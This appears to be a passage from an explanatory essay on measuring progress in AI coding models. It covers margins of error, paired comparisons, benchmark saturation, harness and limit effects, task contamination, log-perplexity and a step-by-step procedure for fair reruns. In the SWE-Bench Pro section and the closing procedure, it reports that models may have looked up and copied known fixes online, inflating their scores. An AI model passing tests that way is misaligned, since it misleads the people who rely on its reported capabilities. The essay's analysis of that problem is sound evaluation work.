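If a model solves 55 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, so the model's rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. Narrowing the margin from ±10 points to ±2 would take about 2,400 tasks, more than most companies could build.

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which gives a margin of error of about ±3.6 points for scores near 50%. Most of the margins on Deng and colleagues' leaderboard match this, but a few look wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 is listed at 29.94% ± 2.15, but 731 tasks should give about ±3.3.

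Small test sets can make even large gaps inconclusive. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% ± 12.9 of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks within five attempts, while GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% ± 19.8. These percentages are consistent with 19 and 15 successes on 21 tasks. AISI considered GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on these shorter tasks but noted that its lead was within the margin of error.

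A company can do better by comparing the models task by task. Suppose last year's model and this year's model each attempt the same 200 tasks:

| | New model solves it | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model solves it** | 92 | 12 |
| **Old model fails** | 20 | 76 |

The old model solves 104 tasks (52%) and the new one solves 112 (56%). If they had attempted two separate sets of 200 tasks, the margin on the four-point difference would be ±9.8 points. On the same tasks, the 168 where both succeed or both fail don't favor either model. Let *b* be the number that only the old model solves, *c* the number that only the new one solves, and *n* the total. Then

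difference = (*c* − *b*) / *n*, with standard error √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*.

With *b* = 12 and *c* = 20, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the difference is 4 ± 5.5 points, a range that still includes zero. If you tossed a fair coin 32 times, once for each task where the models differ, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would come up about one time in five.

Pairing helps because tasks vary in difficulty. If the company happens to pick a difficult batch, both models score lower, but the difference between them changes much less. With the same pattern of results, about 380 paired tasks would be enough for a four-point gap to just exceed its margin of error, compared with about 1,190 tasks in each of two separate sets.

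Published charts rarely allow this because they give only each model's total. If two models score 52% and 56% on the same 200 tasks, the margin of error on the difference could be as small as ±2.7 points, if the new model solves everything the old one does, or as large as ±13.3, if they mostly solve different tasks. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty about the margin for its own tests by publishing four counts like those above, without revealing any code.

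Pairing doesn't remove the randomness between runs. With one attempt per model on each task, some of the 32 tasks where the models' results differ would probably favor the other model if the company ran the test again. Several attempts per task would reduce its effect.

### Why a point isn't always worth the same

Models usually solve the easy tasks first, so how much improvement a percentage point represents depends on which tasks are left. A benchmark might have 20% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 60% that take an hour and 20% that take eight hours. A model that can handle tasks of up to half an hour would score 20%, one that can handle two hours would score 80%, and one that can handle eight hours would score 100%. Each step is a fourfold increase in task length, but the first adds 60 points, the second adds 20, and later models cannot raise the score further.

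Faulty tests shrink the gains further. With the error rates in the earlier example, a perfect model has an observed score of 80%. If a model improves from 90% to 95% correct, its observed score rises only from 73% to 76.5%, even though it makes half as many mistakes. That reduction matters a good deal to the engineer who checks its work.

Saturation can make a test useless for new models. OpenAI didn't run its professional hacking challenges on GPT-5.5 Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them.

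### When the scores stop rising

Flat pass rates across model generations could mean that the models haven't improved, that they have reached the benchmark's ceiling, or that a poor harness is limiting their scores. Examining the unsolved tasks is the best way to tell which.

If the models have stopped improving, engineers given only the task text and the starting state should solve many of the remaining tasks, and the logs should show the models making programming mistakes. If the benchmark has reached its ceiling, most models fail the same few tasks, and engineers either fail them too or find something wrong with the tests. Signs of a weak harness include calls to a missing tool, as with o3-mini, and attempts that run out of time. The quickest check is to run the same model in another harness, since a large jump in its score would suggest that the first harness was holding it back.

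For Monorepo-Bench, we have only indirect evidence. A ceiling is the most likely explanation for the small gains earlier in 2026, because OpenAI said in July that the benchmark was becoming saturated. The models were also still improving at other tasks. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 73.3% of the Cyber Range scenarios, and GPT-5.5 passed 93.3%. But GPT-5.5 did not significantly improve on GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's debugging test either, where its median score was only 50.5%. So progress on this kind of engineering may also have slowed for a while.

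### The rise on SWE-Bench Pro

According to OpenAI, frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks in eight months. Better models don't seem to explain all of this 57-point rise, because the 23.3% was GPT-5's score in Deng and colleagues' original run, and the same model now scores 41.78% on their leaderboard. We can use that figure and GPT-5.4's score on the same leaderboard to divide the rise roughly into three parts.

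| Step | Gain in points | What could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original score to current score | 18.5 | Looser limits, perhaps also effort and repaired tests |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 on the same leaderboard | 17.3 | A better model, a different harness, higher effort, perhaps leaked fixes |
| GPT-5.4 on the leaderboard to the 80.3% that OpenAI cites | 21.2 | Better models, other harnesses, known answers |

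The top row involves no new model. GPT-5 most likely scored higher because it ran again under Scale AI's looser limits on cost and turns, as Claude Sonnet 4 apparently did. Deng and colleagues' leaderboard still ranks such runs alongside others with a cost cap and a 50-turn limit. GPT-5.2 scores about 12 points below its predecessor, GPT-5, and the tighter limits seem a more plausible reason than a worse model.

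Much, but not all, of the 17-point difference in the middle row is probably real improvement. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher effort setting and in Mini-SWE-Agent, where it may have been able to find the fixes. It scored 50.5% in the Center for AI Safety's harness, which hid the fixes. That is less than nine points above GPT-5's current score, though the harness may also have suited GPT-5.4 less well.

In the bottom row, the most worrying possibility is that models found the answers online. SWE-Bench Pro V2 reports that blocking GitHub lowered one leading model's score by about 16 points. If the 80.3% run was inflated by the same amount, that would explain three quarters of the last increase. Together with GPT-5's 18.5 points, it would mean that about 60% of the whole rise came from how people ran the test.

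Results on the startup tasks suggest that the models did get much better. GPT-5 solved 14.9% of these tasks in the original run, and GPT-5.4 later solved 43.4%, a gain of 28.5 points. The gain on the public tasks between the same two runs was 35.8 points. Models couldn't look up the startup fixes on GitHub and are unlikely to have seen them in training, so contamination can't explain most of the startup gain unless those repositories also included their later history. But the looser limits presumably helped here too. Separating the causes would require running GPT-5 and the newest models in the same harness, with the same limits and no access to the fixes.

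### Replacing old tasks

New tasks reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers. OpenAI built a hacking test for GPT-6 Astra from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months because knowledge of older ones might have affected the results. SWE-rebench and similar projects continually build new tasks from recent pull requests.

A drawback of using a new batch of tasks is that its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If last year's model scored 80% on last year's tasks and its successor scores 65% on this year's, the successor may still be better, because the new tasks may be harder. The company can find out by running the old model on the new tasks. If the old model scores 60%, the successor is five percentage points better on the same tasks.

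Reporting results on both the old and new task sets for a while also helps. For GPT-5, OpenAI published results on its older test of responses to disallowed requests, which had become saturated, and on a harder test it had introduced with ChatGPT agent. It planned to stop publishing results on the older test soon afterwards. For pull request tasks, reporting both for a year would show how scores on the old set relate to scores on the new one.

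AI models now write much of the code that companies merge (over 80% of it at Anthropic, by the company's own count), so a benchmark that used to compare models with engineers may increasingly compare them with earlier models. If last year's model wrote both the retry limit and its test, it also chose the name ReadLimitError. A successor with similar naming patterns might produce that name more often than a competitor's model would, which would raise the successor's score a little without any improvement in its engineering.

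Excluding AI-written changes, as Databricks does, causes a different kind of drift, because the changes people still write will probably get harder each year. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed set of older human-written changes, add a fresh batch every few months, and record who wrote each change. The company should report results for the two sets separately, because the fixed set will become contaminated and the fresh set will keep changing.

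### Perplexity as an alternative

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI developers should compare models by log-perplexity, which requires no tasks and measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on this number, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better.

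To calculate it, a developer gives the model a text of *N* tokens and records the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*.

Lower values of this metric are better. OpenAI measures it on its internal codebase because the company relies on it most to judge progress in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the company uses a fixed snapshot of its code that it keeps out of training.

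GPT-3.5 had a next-token loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

This method suits comparisons across generations because the same text can test GPT-3.5 and a model released four years later. It has no harness, task description or hidden test that could change, and the score doesn't depend on how many attempts a model gets. The score also reflects small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

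The main problem with comparing models by perplexity is that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph although almost three years separate them. Over roughly that period, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about a third to about 80%, and someone watching only perplexity would have missed most of that improvement.

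Comparisons can also go wrong when models use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a file into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80, and another splits it into 200 longer tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the file equally well, but the second model looks worse because its loss per token is higher. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and according to thezvi, the graph may not correct for this. If it doesn't, and the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, OpenAI's later models are better relative to GPT-4 than they look. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens would solve this.

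The dataset is harder to share. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are comparable because OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use the set and both companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this access "a special case". Other companies would need a common text that none of them had trained on. Code from one company could favor models trained on similar code, and AI-written code could favor models from the same family as the one that wrote it, since they may predict it better.

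Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data. Nobody knows the lowest score a perfect predictor could reach, so it's hard to tell how much a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 matters. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

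Perplexity seems useful to track alongside pass rates. Thezvi reads the graph as showing that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.3-Codex was only "close to" its predecessors on Monorepo-Bench. This is further evidence that the benchmark had stalled rather than the models, but it is weak because better prediction doesn't necessarily produce better pull requests.

### How to make a fair comparison

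The most important step is to rerun the old model. Irregular, an AI security company, tested how well GPT-5.2 Thinking could avoid detection during simulated attacks, and OpenAI reported a 73% success rate in December 2025. When Irregular ran the model again for the February system card, OpenAI reported 53%, the same as for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex would have looked 20 points worse than the older model if OpenAI had used the December figure. The rerun was still imperfect because Irregular ran the two models in different harnesses and may have used different tasks the second time.

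Using one harness for both models can be unfair if it suits only one of them. A company that can afford it should run each model in both the old and the new harness. Suppose the old model scores 40% in the old harness and 52% in the new one, while the new model scores 50% and 65%. The change of model then accounts for 10 to 13 points of the 25-point rise from 40% to 65%, and the change of harness accounts for 12 to 15.

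For most companies, this procedure should be enough:

1. Fix the tasks, task text and hidden tests, and remove broken tasks before looking at either model's score.
2. Run both models at about the same time, with the same version of the harness and the same tools and limits. Block access to the known answers.
3. Give each model the same number of attempts per task, preferably at least three, and count an empty patch as a failure.
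4. Report how many tasks both models solved, how many only one solved and how many neither solved, along with the difference and its margin of error.
5. Read the logs for the tasks that only one model solved. In the example with 200 tasks there are 32 of these, few enough for an engineer to check for faulty tests, tool errors and copied fixes.
6. When adding new tasks, run both models on them and report the results separately from the old set.
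7. Save every patch. If someone later finds a faulty test, the company can regrade the old model's work even after its developer has withdrawn the model.
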